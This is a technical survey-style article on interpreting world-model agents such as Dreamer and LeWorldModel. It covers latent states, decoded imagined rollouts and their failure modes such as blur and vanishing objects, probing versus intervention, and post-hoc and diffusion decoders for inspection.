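# Interpreting the latent states and imagined futures of world-model agents

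## What is inside a world-model agent that can be inspected?

A world-model agent is a program, typically one that plays a video game or controls a robot, that learns to predict how its surroundings will change and relies on those predictions in choosing its actions. The part that predicts is the world model. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write it as a probability distribution over what comes next:

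$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $o$ is an observation such as a camera image, $a$ is an action, $r$ is a reward (a number that scores how the agent is doing), and $\theta$ denotes the learned parameters. The latent state $s$ is the vector of numbers that encodes the model's summary of the present or its prediction of a future moment. Latent states need interpreting because training, not a designer, determines what each number means.

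Before the current wave of deep learning, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with an extra module, called a "world model", that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. In 2018 he and David Ha built a neural version with separate parts for vision, memory and control. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) still uses it as the introductory example.

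Language-model agents usually write readable text as they work, while the agents described here output only button presses or motor commands. Unless someone can read their latent states and predictions, people can detect a bad forecast or an unwanted aim only after the agent has acted on it.

### Dreamer, component by component

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) introduced the Dreamer family of agents in *Dream to Control*. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) presented the third generation, Dreamer 3, in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. They ran it with a single configuration on more than 150 tasks, including collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Dreamer 3's world model has six parts. In the table, $x_t$ is the observation at time $t$, a hat marks a prediction, and "$\sim$" means the model samples randomly from a distribution.

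| Part | Equation | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | $h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | The recurrent state $h$, a running memory |
| Encoder | $z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ | The stochastic state $z$, from memory and the current observation |
| Dynamics predictor | $\hat z_t \sim p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$ | A guess at $z$ from memory alone |
| Reward head | $\hat r_t \sim p_\phi(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | The predicted reward |
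| Continuation head | $\hat c_t \sim p_\phi(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | 1 if the episode goes on, 0 if it ends |
| Decoder | $\hat x_t \sim p_\phi(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | An image |

The latent state has a recurrent part $h$ and a stochastic part $z$. The model computes $h$ deterministically from previous steps, so $h$ can carry information about things that have left the camera's view. The stochastic part $z$ adds information from the current frame, and because the model samples it, it can also represent uncertainty about what is there. Dreamer 3 samples $z$ from a set of categorical distributions, so each component of $z$ takes one of a fixed set of values instead of varying continuously. All downstream components take the pair $s_t = \{h_t, z_t\}$ as input.

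Training adjusts all six parts together on recorded experience. A prediction loss trains the decoder and the other two heads to match the real image, reward and continuation flag. A dynamics loss pulls the dynamics predictor's distribution toward the encoder's, with the difference measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A third loss uses the same measure, at a tenth of the weight, to pull the encoder's distribution toward the dynamics predictor's, which makes the encoder's output easier to predict. This could push the encoder toward states that carry no information, because those are the easiest to predict. To counter this, Hafner and colleagues switch off both KL terms whenever they fall below about 1.44 bits, leaving only the prediction loss active.

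In *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the encoder's distribution over states after seeing the image the posterior, and the dynamics predictor's distribution before seeing it the prior. Once training has brought the two close together, the agent can use the prior in place of the posterior when there is no image.

The decoder affects the agent only by training $h$ and $z$ to retain what was in the image. The agent does not use the images the decoder produces. *Dream to Control* describes the corresponding component as "only used to provide a learning signal".

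The remaining two networks turn the latent state into behaviour. The actor maps it directly to an action, $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The value head, which the Dreamer papers call the critic or value model, estimates the return, meaning the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for slightly less:

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}, \qquad \gamma = 0.997$$

In Dreamer 3, the value head outputs a distribution over returns. If a state could turn out either very well or very badly, the distribution can have two peaks, while the average would fall somewhere between them.

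### How a rollout comes about

A rollout, or imagined future, is a sequence of latent states that the model predicts one after another without new observations. Oh describes the general loop. The agent starts from a real observation $x_k$ and its memory $h_k$, from which the encoder computes $z_k$. The actor samples an action from $h_k$ and $z_k$, and the sequence model uses that action to update the memory to $h_{k+1}$. The dynamics predictor then replaces the encoder and samples $z_{k+1}$ from $h_{k+1}$ alone. The new pair goes back to the actor and the loop repeats, for 16 steps in Dreamer 3. The decoder can produce an image from the latent state at any step, but the loop doesn't need it. Because both the actor and the dynamics predictor sample, rollouts from the same starting point can diverge, so a single rollout shows only one of the many futures the model could generate.

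Dreamer learns its behaviour from these rollouts. The reward, continuation and value heads annotate every step, and a recursion combines their outputs into an estimated return:

$$R_t^{\lambda} = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\, v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big), \qquad R_T^{\lambda} = v_T$$

The return at each imagined step is the predicted reward plus, if the episode continues, a blend of the value head's estimate $v$ and the return computed from the rest of the rollout, weighted by $\lambda$. At the last step $T$, the return is just the value head's estimate, which covers everything beyond the horizon. Training then makes the actor more likely to repeat imagined actions whose return exceeded the value estimate and less likely to repeat the others. In the environment, Dreamer 3 samples its actions from the actor without lookahead.

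In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4, the newest version, to collect Minecraft diamonds using only recorded play. A tokenizer (an encoder and decoder pair) compresses the video, and a transformer replaces the recurrent state, but the policy, reward and value heads remain. The parts of the transformer that receive the task can read everything else, but the designers kept everything else from reading them, so the task can influence the predicted future only through the agent's actions. Someone inspecting a rollout from Dreamer 4 can therefore treat it as a forecast of what follows from certain actions, with no direct influence from the agent's current task.

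### A model that never predicts pixels

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns to predict the latent state of missing or future input rather than the input itself, so its latent states don't have to reproduce the image. *VJEPA* (2026) credits the computer scientist Yann LeCun with first proposing such models as a basis for agents that plan without reconstructing what they see. According to *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), the approach assumes that the future is easier to predict in a learned space than in the space of raw observations, and that requiring latent states to be predictable pushes the encoder toward meaningful representations.

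LeWorldModel, by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, is a compact example with about 15 million parameters. It has two parts:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}_\theta(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}_\phi(z_t, a_t)$$

The encoder turns a frame of 224 by 224 pixels into 192 numbers. The predictor takes that vector, together with up to two earlier ones depending on the task, and the action, and puts out the vector it expects next. Both learn from recorded frames and actions, with no rewards anywhere in the data. The loss has two terms:

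$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the real next frame. Because the encoder also produces the target, the model could make every prediction perfect by mapping every image to the same vector, a failure called collapse. The second term, SIGReg, prevents this by keeping the latent states spread out. It projects a batch of them ($Z$) onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any projection that does not look like a bell curve, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared variants of the model on PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The variant without SIGReg succeeded in 2% of attempts, against 49% for the ordinary version.

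Nothing in this loss compares images, so a decoder would have nothing to do in training. Nothing in the planning compares images either. LeWorldModel has no actor; a planner, meaning a search procedure that compares rollouts of candidate action sequences, picks its actions. A person supplies a picture of the desired outcome, the encoder turns it into a goal latent state $z_g$, and the planner looks for actions whose rollout ends near it:

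$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert_2^2$$

The planner searches for actions using the cross-entropy method. It draws 300 random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, and the predictor rolls each one out for five steps, where each step is a block of five actions. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between its predicted end point and the goal. It keeps the 30 best, shifts the distribution's mean and spread to match them, and draws again, for up to 30 rounds on PushT and 10 on the other tasks. The agent carries out all five steps of the chosen plan, then plans again from what it sees. On PushT, an inspector could save as many as 9,000 candidate futures for every 25 actions. However, the chosen plan is the mean of the final distribution and need not match any candidate the planner scored, so the inspector may have to run the predictor again to see its rollout.

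Larger systems use the same method. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies it to a robot, which executes only the first action of each plan before planning again. *RoboJEPA* (2026) scales it up with large amounts of data from several kinds of robot.

The planner minimises the score $C$, but a plan can score well without getting closer to success. Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, point out that distance in the latent space does not measure progress on the task. SIGReg pushes latent states to spread out in every direction, including directions that carry no signal, so noise fills those directions and adds to the distance. Jang and Ryoo kept the encoder, predictor and search unchanged and measured distance only along the directions that change most predictably over time. Success rose by up to 54.7 percentage points on two-dimensional navigation tasks, but the gain was marginal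 on block pushing and robot-arm tasks.

### What an inspector can record

| | Dreamer 3 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Present latent state | $h_t$ and $z_t$ | $z_t$, 192 numbers |
| Rollouts | One per run of the loop, with actions from the actor | One per candidate action sequence |
| Pictures | From the decoder that shaped the latent state | Only from a decoder added later |
| Predicted reward and continuation | At every step | None |
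| Predicted value | A distribution over returns | None |
| Choice of action | The actor's action probabilities | Candidate plans, the 30 best of each round, the final plan |
| Score of a plan | None when acting | Distance to the goal's latent state |
| Surprise | KL divergence between prior and posterior | Distance between predicted and encoded latent state |

A decoder added later, called a post-hoc decoder, learns to draw images from the latent states of a finished, frozen model and is used only for inspection. Maes and colleagues built one for LeWorldModel as a diagnostic tool. Surprise, in the last row, is the gap between the latent state a model predicted and the one it computes from what the agent then observed. An inspector can track it while the agent runs, without decoded images or labels.

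The table also shows where to find each agent's goal. LeWorldModel's goal can be inspected directly, because a person chose the goal image and the distance formula is known. Training encodes a Dreamer actor's goal in its weights, and the reward and value heads give only indirect evidence of it.

### Decodable and used

Most of what an inspector can record is a list of numbers. Researchers most often interpret these numbers by training a probe, a small model that predicts some known quantity from frozen latent states. For example, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) reports that a linear probe on IRIS, a transformer world model for Atari games, recovered the ball's position in Pong with an R-squared of 0.97.

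R-squared compares the probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ are the true values, $\hat y_i$ the probe's predictions and $\bar y$ the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a negative score means the probe did worse than that, as when a probe on raw pixels instead of latent states got −1.31 for the ball's position. Some papers, *LeWorldModel* among them, report the Pearson correlation $r$, which is more forgiving. It asks whether predictions rise and fall with the truth and ignores whether they are the right size. In the PushT results, linear probes for the agent's location on two different models reached correlations of 0.977 and 0.974, yet the first probe's mean squared error was some 36 times the second's.

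Information is decodable if a probe or a decoder can recover it, and used if changing it changes the model's predictions or the agent's actions in the expected way. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing in language models, explains why decodable information may not be used. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a good score shows what the latent states contain, not whether the model uses it. In one experiment covered by the review, researchers removed grammatical properties from a language model's internal representations, and some properties that probes had recovered easily mattered little to the model's performance. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* reports a similar result for planners. A linear probe recovered the physical state equally well from two versions of LeWorldModel, with an R-squared of 0.90, but one version succeeded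 on PushT 49% of the time and the other 93%. This comparison did not alter the latent states, so it is weaker evidence about use, but it does show that a probe score does not measure how well the agent can act on the information.

Researchers can test directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds through an intervention, in which they deliberately change a latent state and observe what changes downstream. In the game Breakout, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* shifted the internal states of IRIS along the directions its probes had found, and the changes in the model's predictions correlated with the size of the shift at 0.96 or more. This links the probed information to the world model's predictions. Testing whether an agent's choice of action depends on that information requires a further experiment that includes the actor or planner.

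Three more terms are useful for judging any display that an inspection method shows a person. Legibility is how well the person can follow the display. Coverage is how much it includes of what determined the decision. Faithfulness is whether it reflects the computation that produced the decision. A short film of LeWorldModel's chosen plan would be highly legible but have low coverage, since it would leave out the distance scores and the thousands of rejected candidates. Its faithfulness would depend on whether the decoder drew only what the latent states contained or filled in the rest from its training images.

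## What does a decoded rollout show, and what does it miss?

In a Dreamer-style agent, the decoder can turn each latent state of a rollout into a frame, producing a short video of the future the model predicts. The video is easy to follow, but its errors are often hard to see because a wrong frame can look as convincing as a right one.

### Rendering an imagined future

An inspector can render a rollout in four steps:

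1. Run the encoder and the sequence model over some real frames to get a starting state. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner and colleagues used the first five images of a recorded episode.
2. Choose the actions. Recorded actions from the same episode let the inspector compare each frame with what really happened next. Actions sampled from the actor show where the agent's own behaviour would lead, according to the model, but checking them means carrying out the same actions in the environment.
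3. Run the sequence model and dynamics predictor forward without further images. *Dream to Control* did this for 45 steps.
4. Pass each latent state through the decoder.

Decoded frames can be shown alongside the outputs of the model's other heads. *DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) displays a driving agent's predicted frames with scores from its reward model, red for collision risk and green for safe. The scores make the display more complete, because the agent's policy learns from them and not from the frames. During training, the system skips decoding to save time.

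A decoded rollout is only one sample, so seeing a car turn left in it doesn't show whether the model gave that turn a probability of 90% or 10%. Decoding many rollouts from the same start gives a rough estimate, but estimating the chance of a rare event takes a lot of them. If the model gives a crash a 5% chance, ten rollouts will include no crash about 60% of the time, and fifty will include none about 8% of the time.

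### Futures averaged together

Repeated sampling shows the alternatives only if the latent distribution represents them separately. Wong (2026), in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, points out that a single Gaussian can't do this, because if a path goes either left or right, its mean lies on an impossible path down the middle. Wong replaced Dreamer 3's categorical latent variables with Gaussian ones and trained the agent on a game of tag in which the pursuers switch at random between chasing and intercepting. The agent tended to freeze briefly when a pursuer changed strategy. A version that carried two sampled states forward in parallel reacted faster and scored 4.5% better.

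This evidence is suggestive at best, because the improvement was smaller than the variation between training runs, and Wong inferred the averaging from the agent's hesitation, not from decoded states. Dreamer 3's categorical variables can represent "left or right" without averaging the two, so its rollouts may not have this problem.

Its decoder can still average, however. Dreamer's image loss is the squared difference between drawn and real pixel values, and the picture that minimises the expected squared error is the mean of all images compatible with the latent state:

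$$\hat x(s) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid s]$$

Suppose the state records that a ball is in play but not where, and the ball is equally likely to be in any of 100 places. The best picture gives each place 1% of the ball's brightness, so a viewer couldn't tell it from a frame in which the model predicts no ball. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) describes this drift toward a blurry mean as a long-standing fault of predictors trained on pixels.

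The same formula explains how a decoder can draw detail that the latent state lacks. If a wall looks the same in every training image, the decoder can store it in its weights and draw it perfectly whatever the state contains. If two objects always appeared together in training, the decoder can draw both from a state that records only one.

Dreamer 4 produces sharper pictures for two reasons. It generates each frame's latent state by refining random noise in four passes, which tends to produce one particular future rather than an average of possible ones. Its tokenizer is also trained with a perceptual loss, which scores whether two images look alike, in addition to a loss that compares their pixels. A sharp frame is therefore weak evidence that the model's prediction was certain about what the frame shows.

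### Small objects barely count

The image loss adds up squared errors over all pixels, so an object affects training roughly in proportion to its area. A 64 × 64 colour frame contains 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values. In a game like Pong, the ball is essential to play, but a ball two pixels wide and two pixels high accounts for only 12 of those values, or about 0.1%. If values run from 0 to 1 and the ball contrasts with its background as strongly as possible, leaving it out adds 12 to the loss. Getting every value in the frame wrong by 1/32, or about 8 levels on the usual 0–255 brightness scale, also adds 12, though this error is hard to notice.

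In *Dreaming*, Okada and Taniguchi (2020) show five simulated robot tasks in which Dreamer's decoder failed to put small or thin objects in the right place. They call this failure "object vanishing" and attribute it to the weak error signal such objects produce.

Ferraro, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation*, trained Dreamer to move a simulated arm to a target and varied how large the target appeared. When it was less than 5 pixels across, the model predicted its position poorly and the policy had difficulty reaching it. Giving the target more weight in the loss improved its reconstruction and let the agent learn the task, although the best weight depended on the environment. Here, the target's absence from the decoded images correctly indicated that the latent state lacked information about its position,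 since the actor, which never sees those images, failed too.

An object missing from a decoded rollout may still be represented in the latent state. The reward and continuation heads also shape that state during training, so it can retain the position of an object that affects reward even if drawing the object barely reduces the reconstruction loss. An inspector who sees no ball in the decoded frames needs a probe to find out whether the latent state holds the ball's position.

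Large, predictable scenery causes the opposite problem. Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, put a simulated running cheetah in front of a grid of random colours that depended only on the time and the agent's previous action. The background was intricate, fully predictable and useless for running. Dreamer 3 reproduced the background very well, but drew the cheetah unclearly or replaced it with background, especially in positions where the outcome of a movement was uncertain. Anyone judging the model by its overall pixel error would have rated it highly.

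To help locate where information was lost, an inspector can decode both the state that the encoder computes from a real frame and the state that the model predicts for the same moment, then compare the images. *Masked World Models for Visual Control* (2022) gives an example from a task in which a robot arm has to reach a red block. The model's reconstructions of real frames included the irrelevant blue and orange blocks, but its predicted frames left them out while placing the red block correctly. The encoder had evidently kept the extra blocks and the dynamics model had dropped them. DreamerV2's predicted frames, by contrast, got the red block's position wrong.

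### How far ahead the picture holds

In a rollout, each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so errors accumulate. *HaM-World* (2026) reports that Dreamer 3's squared prediction error rose from 7.20 to 80.20 as rollouts lengthened to 20 steps. In *Tape* (2026), a benchmark of simple grid worlds whose rules can change, the error of a Dreamer 3-style model grew about fourfold by step 16.

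*JointGV* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the drift in images. They ran Dreamer 3 and DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of a pretrained image encoder, for 32 steps and compared the predicted frames with the real ones. They scored pixels and overall visual similarity, and used a separate network to read the positions of the body's joints from the images. They also tested on recordings of a real robot balancing a pole. The predicted pole blurred and leaned further and further from the true one, and DINO-WM's angle was off by an average of 12.56 degrees over the 32 steps. They then added a module that tracks the scene's parts as a graph and uses their predicted motion to correct the latent state. This reduced the error to 6.69 degrees.

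In a simulated version of the pole task, an actor trained on the uncorrected rollouts completed none of 50 episodes, while one trained on corrected rollouts completed 46. Comparing the original rollouts with real frames could have revealed the fault before anyone ran the agent.

Part of the error in late frames may come from the decoder. In *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) note that Dreamer's decoder is trained only on states that the encoder has tied to real observations. Late in a rollout, it has to decode states unlike any in its training. They trained a small world model on a chaotic equation, with and without an extra loss on decoded rollouts. With the extra loss, the forecast's error took 6.97 time units to cross a standard threshold, up from 3.87 without it. The predicted states improved somewhat, and so did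 the decoding. When both versions' predicted states were equally far from the true ones, the decoder trained with the extra loss had an error of 0.28, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary decoder.

Nobody knows how large this effect is in Dreamer. Hafner's group considered training on decoded rollouts for PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, but judged that it would take too much computation for images. Until someone measures the effect, a smeared frame at step 40 could mean that the latent state no longer matches the scene, or that the decoder is rendering a roughly correct state badly. With a recording of the real episode, the inspector can encode the true frame for that step and compare the result directly with the imagined latent state.

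### Plausible and wrong

Some errors are harder to notice than blur because the picture still looks fine. In a 64-step rollout shown in *Frozen Flows Forget*, a robot gripper picks up an object, the object disappears between steps 28 and 40, and then it reappears in the target basket. Someone who checked only the first and last frames would see a successful delivery. *WoVR* (2026), which uses a world model to train robot policies, describes long rollouts that ended in success when the real attempt had failed. Rollouts started close to the decisive moment predicted the failure correctly, which suggests that an inspector should start rollouts there rather than at the beginning of the episode.

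Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, looked for a subtler fault in a published Dreamer 3 agent that controls a two-legged walker. They varied the friction of the ground across 13 levels, showed the model five frames from each setting and let it predict 64 steps. To compare imagined with real walking, they measured how far each state departs from a simple extrapolation of the one before:

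$$\text{iKCE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \hat x_{t+1} - \text{kin}(\hat x_t) \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat x$ contains the body's height and vertical speed, and $\text{kin}$ extrapolates them, ignoring forces. As the ground became slippery, the agent's real reward fell from about 650 to about 200. The measure rose for the real walker but stayed flat for the imagined one. The model predicted much the same gait on ground where the agent could no longer walk.

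Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the model continues familiar motion and doesn't represent the forces behind it. They acknowledge a simpler possible explanation. Five frames cover less than one stride, so the model may have had too little evidence that the ground was slippery. Either way, a smooth walk in the decoded rollout isn't evidence that the agent will stay upright.

Drawing the actual outcome and the prediction in the same frame makes such errors easier to spot. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) does this for a four-legged robot, showing the real pose as a translucent figure behind the predicted one. The poses stayed close for 32 steps, the length of the rollouts used in training. After that, the baseline model's predicted pose diverged from the real one, and by step 96 the predicted robot had collapsed. The drawing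 can't show drift across the ground, because the model's data include neither the robot's position nor its heading and both figures therefore stand on the same spot.

Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 accurately predicts many object interactions in Minecraft, well ahead of earlier world models. Their decoded training rollouts show the agent breaking blocks, using tools and operating crafting tables. Several design choices are meant to limit drift. The network predicts the clean latent state directly, because the more common method of predicting the change from noise to data produced subtle errors that built up over long videos. During generation, the model also receives slightly noisy versions of its earlier states, which makes it less sensitive to its own errors. The reported accuracy concerns events, such as whether a block breaks when the agent hits it. An inspector would also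 want to know how quickly the error grows from frame to frame, to decide how much of a rollout to trust.

### What a study of an agent's dreams could conclude

Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used decoded rollouts, which they call dreams, to explain an agent's behaviour. They trained DreamerV2 in a two-dimensional world with two patches of food. The longer the agent stayed in a patch, the less reward it received per step and the darker the patch became. According to the marginal value theorem, a rule from ecology, a forager should leave a patch when the patch's current yield falls to the average rate the forager can achieve overall, including travel time. DreamerV2 left close to that moment on all four maps. PPO, a standard algorithm that learns without a world model, stayed much too long.

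The researchers then gave the agent one observation, let it choose its own actions for 50 imagined steps, compared with only 15 in training, and decoded the results. The decoded frames reproduced the darkening of the patch and the layout of the map, and in some of them the agent left a depleted patch. Fonseca and colleagues also plotted 20,000 latent states on a plane with t-SNE, which places similar vectors near each other. When they coloured each point by the value head's estimate, they saw distinct groups. States with plenty of food had high values, and states in which the other patch was out of view had low ones.

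This evidence supports the conclusion that the latent states contain information about food and layout, and that the model can carry it forward plausibly for 50 steps. Fonseca and colleagues also credit the agent's good timing to its ability to anticipate, which the dreams don't establish. They judged the dreams by eye and didn't measure how far the dreams departed from what would have happened. The patch is also a large block of colour, which a pixel loss favours. Like Dreamer 3, DreamerV2 acts without lookahead, so it doesn't imagine leaving before it decides to leave. Anticipation may well have shaped the actor during training, but the comparison with PPO doesn't establish this, because PPO differs from DreamerV2 in many ways besides lacking a world model, and the researchers tuned neither algorithm.

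The map of latent states uses only the stochastic part of the state, 32 variables with 32 possible values each. It leaves out the recurrent memory, which the value head also uses. The value head computes its estimate from the latent state, so similar states should receive similar colours in any trained agent. The groups help identify states worth decoding, but they don't show how the agent decides.

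### Good control from inaccurate rollouts

In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that performs well must also be predicting well, using three simulated control tasks. They rolled each model forward for one second and used R-squared to compare the predicted latent state with the one its encoder computed from the real future. The table shows the R-squared averaged over the tasks and the reward on each task, out of 1,000.

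| Model | Rollout accuracy | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec (best version) | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

TD-MPC2, a planning agent that learns from rewards and has no decoder, earned high rewards on all three tasks even though its rollouts matched the real future poorly. The best version of world2vec, a new model from Schmidt and colleagues, predicted the future far better but still failed at CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart.

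The comparison is somewhat unfair to Dreamer 3 and TD-MPC2. Both learned from their own increasingly skilled behaviour, while the test episodes came from random actions, so they had to predict situations they might rarely have seen late in training. Even so, there are good reasons to expect that an agent can earn high reward despite inaccurate predictions. An agent that observes its surroundings again after every action or two can correct a poor forecast before it does harm. A planner needs its model to rank actions correctly, and a model can do that even when its predictions are systematically wrong. The failure that Lyu and colleagues found in the pole task shows that bad rollouts can ruin an agent's performance, but an inspector can't assume that they will, or that an agent that performs well has accurate rollouts.

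### Agents that drop the decoder

Designers have two main reasons to train a world model without reconstructing images. One is distraction. As in the cheetah example, a model with limited capacity uses it on whatever fills the frame. The other is the decoder's size. Okada and Taniguchi point out that the decoder needs many parameters, although neither planning nor policy learning uses it. Even *Dream to Control* considered alternatives, including a model that learns only by predicting rewards. Hafner and colleagues argued that predicting rewards should be enough in principle if the data is plentiful and varied, but rare rewards give the model little to learn from.

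Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, removed the image loss from Dreamer 3 and replaced it with a prediction in latent space. A feature extractor turns each frame into a vector $u$, and the model learns to predict the next frame's vector from its memory, with a loss that rewards pointing in the same direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDP}} = -\sum_t \cos(u_{t+1}, \hat u_{t+1})$$

On Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft whose score rewards agents for unlocking a wide range of achievements, Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2% and Dreamer 3 scored 14.5%, a difference that could be chance. Dreamer 3 collected more total reward, 11.7 against 9.8. With neither the image loss nor its replacement, the score fell to 3.2%, so the model needed something rich to predict, but it didn't have to be pixels.

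MuZero, DeepMind's agent for board games and Atari, takes a more radical approach and learns its model by predicting quantities that matter for choosing moves, such as rewards and values. *MuDreamer* (2024) applies this idea to Dreamer, partly because Dreamer sometimes missed small objects, like the ball in a ball-and-cup task. MuDreamer's model learns to predict the value of each state and the action that led to it. According to Hauri and Zenke, it matched Dreamer on Atari and standard control tasks and did better when the backgrounds were natural videos, but it reached only 7.3% on Crafter.

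Someone inspecting these agents can still read predicted rewards and values where the model has heads for them, and can still measure surprise. But training no longer pushes the latent state to retain the scene. If two situations call for the same action and lead to the same reward, a MuZero-type model can represent both with a single vector. A decoder given that vector could not tell the situations apart and could at best draw their average.

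As a compromise, Hutson and colleagues kept Dreamer's decoder but weighted each pixel's error by how strongly the actor's output responded to that pixel, averaged over the object it belonged to. This roughly doubled the agent's robustness to the distracting background. It also helps anyone inspecting the agent, because the decoder is now trained to be most accurate on the things that affect the agent's actions. The weights can be displayed as a map of what the actor responds to. In some frames, the map highlighted the cheetah's rear leg when it was the only leg near the ground.

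Hauri and Zenke include some decoded images from Dreamer-CDP. They trained the decoder separately and kept its learning signal from reaching the rest of the model, so the images show what could be recovered from latent states that were not trained for image reconstruction.

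## How can a model without a decoder be made to produce pictures?

Hauri and Zenke's decoder for Dreamer-CDP is a post-hoc decoder. The same method works on any model that turns images into latent states, including joint-embedding models. It has four steps:

1. Freeze the finished model so that its latent states can't change.
2. Run the encoder over recorded images and store each image with its latent state.
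3. Train a second network to produce the image from the latent state.
4. Run the predictor forward and give its predicted states to the new network.

The decoder is trained only on states from the encoder, but in step 4 it receives states from the predictor. This works as long as the two kinds of state are similar, and a joint-embedding model is trained to make them so. If they diverge late in a rollout, the decoder has to produce pictures from states unlike those it was trained on, as Dreamer's decoder does.

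### One picture per latent state

The simplest post-hoc decoder is deterministic, so a given latent state always produces the same image. Training typically minimises the squared pixel error:

$$\min_\omega \; \mathbb{E}_o \, \lVert D_\omega(\mathrm{enc}_\theta(o)) - o \rVert_2^2$$

Here $D_\omega$ is the decoder, and only its parameters $\omega$ change.

Maes and colleagues built a deterministic decoder for LeWorldModel that turns the 192 numbers of the model's latent state back into a frame of 150,528 colour values. The decoder divides the picture into 196 patches and has a learned vector, called a query, for each one. The queries gather information from the latent state through several layers of cross-attention, an operation that lets each query draw on a set of input vectors. A final linear layer turns each query into the pixels of its patch.

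Because the latent state is a single vector, cross-attention passes the same information to every patch. The decoded patches differ only because each has its own query, which stays the same from image to image. The decoder can therefore produce fixed scenery from its weights, and the latent state has to supply only what changes.

Like Dreamer's decoder, a decoder trained on squared error produces averages, so blur can indicate what the latent state doesn't specify. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) shows this in LeWAM, a joint-embedding model for robot control, using a plain convolutional decoder. On PushT, the decoded frames consistently showed where the T-shaped block was, but its rotation was blurry. The blur appeared in both imagined frames and reconstructions of real ones. Reconstruction doesn't use the predictor, so either the encoder had lost the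 rotation or the decoder couldn't recover it.

### Many pictures per latent state

A conditional diffusion model can show, one at a time, the separate alternatives that are hidden in a blurred average. Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, and a conditional one also receives the latent state at every step.

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, used this approach to inspect image encoders. Their decoder, RCDM (representation-conditioned diffusion model), learns by taking a real image $x$, adding noise $\epsilon$ and estimating that noise from the noisy image and the image's representation $s_x$:

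$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert g_\omega(x + \epsilon,\; s_x) - \epsilon \rVert$$

When the noise is strong, the noisy image contains little information about the original, so the network has to rely on $s_x$. A linear layer compresses the representation from 2,048 numbers to 512, which then adjust the normalisation layers throughout the image network. Bordes and colleagues used no class labels, so the representation is the network's only guide to which image to draw. After training, an inspector can generate different samples from the same representation by starting from fresh noise each time.

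Bordes and colleagues' rule for reading the samples is that whatever stays the same across them is in the representation, while the decoder supplied whatever varies.

Suppose a model's training scenes contain one cube, which is pure red, green or blue equally often. An inspector samples 12 pictures from one latent state. The cube is at the left edge of the table in all 12, but it is red in five, blue in four and green in three. By the rule, the state contains the cube's position but not its colour. A deterministic decoder would draw a dark grey cube at the left edge from the same state, because dark grey is the average of the three colours.

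The rule is less reliable for features that stay the same. An ideal conditional decoder draws samples from

$$p(x \mid z) \propto p(z \mid x)\, p(x)$$

where $p(z \mid x)$ measures how well image $x$ fits the latent state $z$, and $p(x)$ measures how common such images were in the decoder's training data. Either factor can make a feature constant. If nine out of ten training cubes had been red, five samples from a state with no colour information would all be red 59% of the time. If every cube had been red, no number of samples would reveal that the state lacked colour. The rule can also fail for features that vary, because a poorly trained decoder may ignore information that the state does contain.

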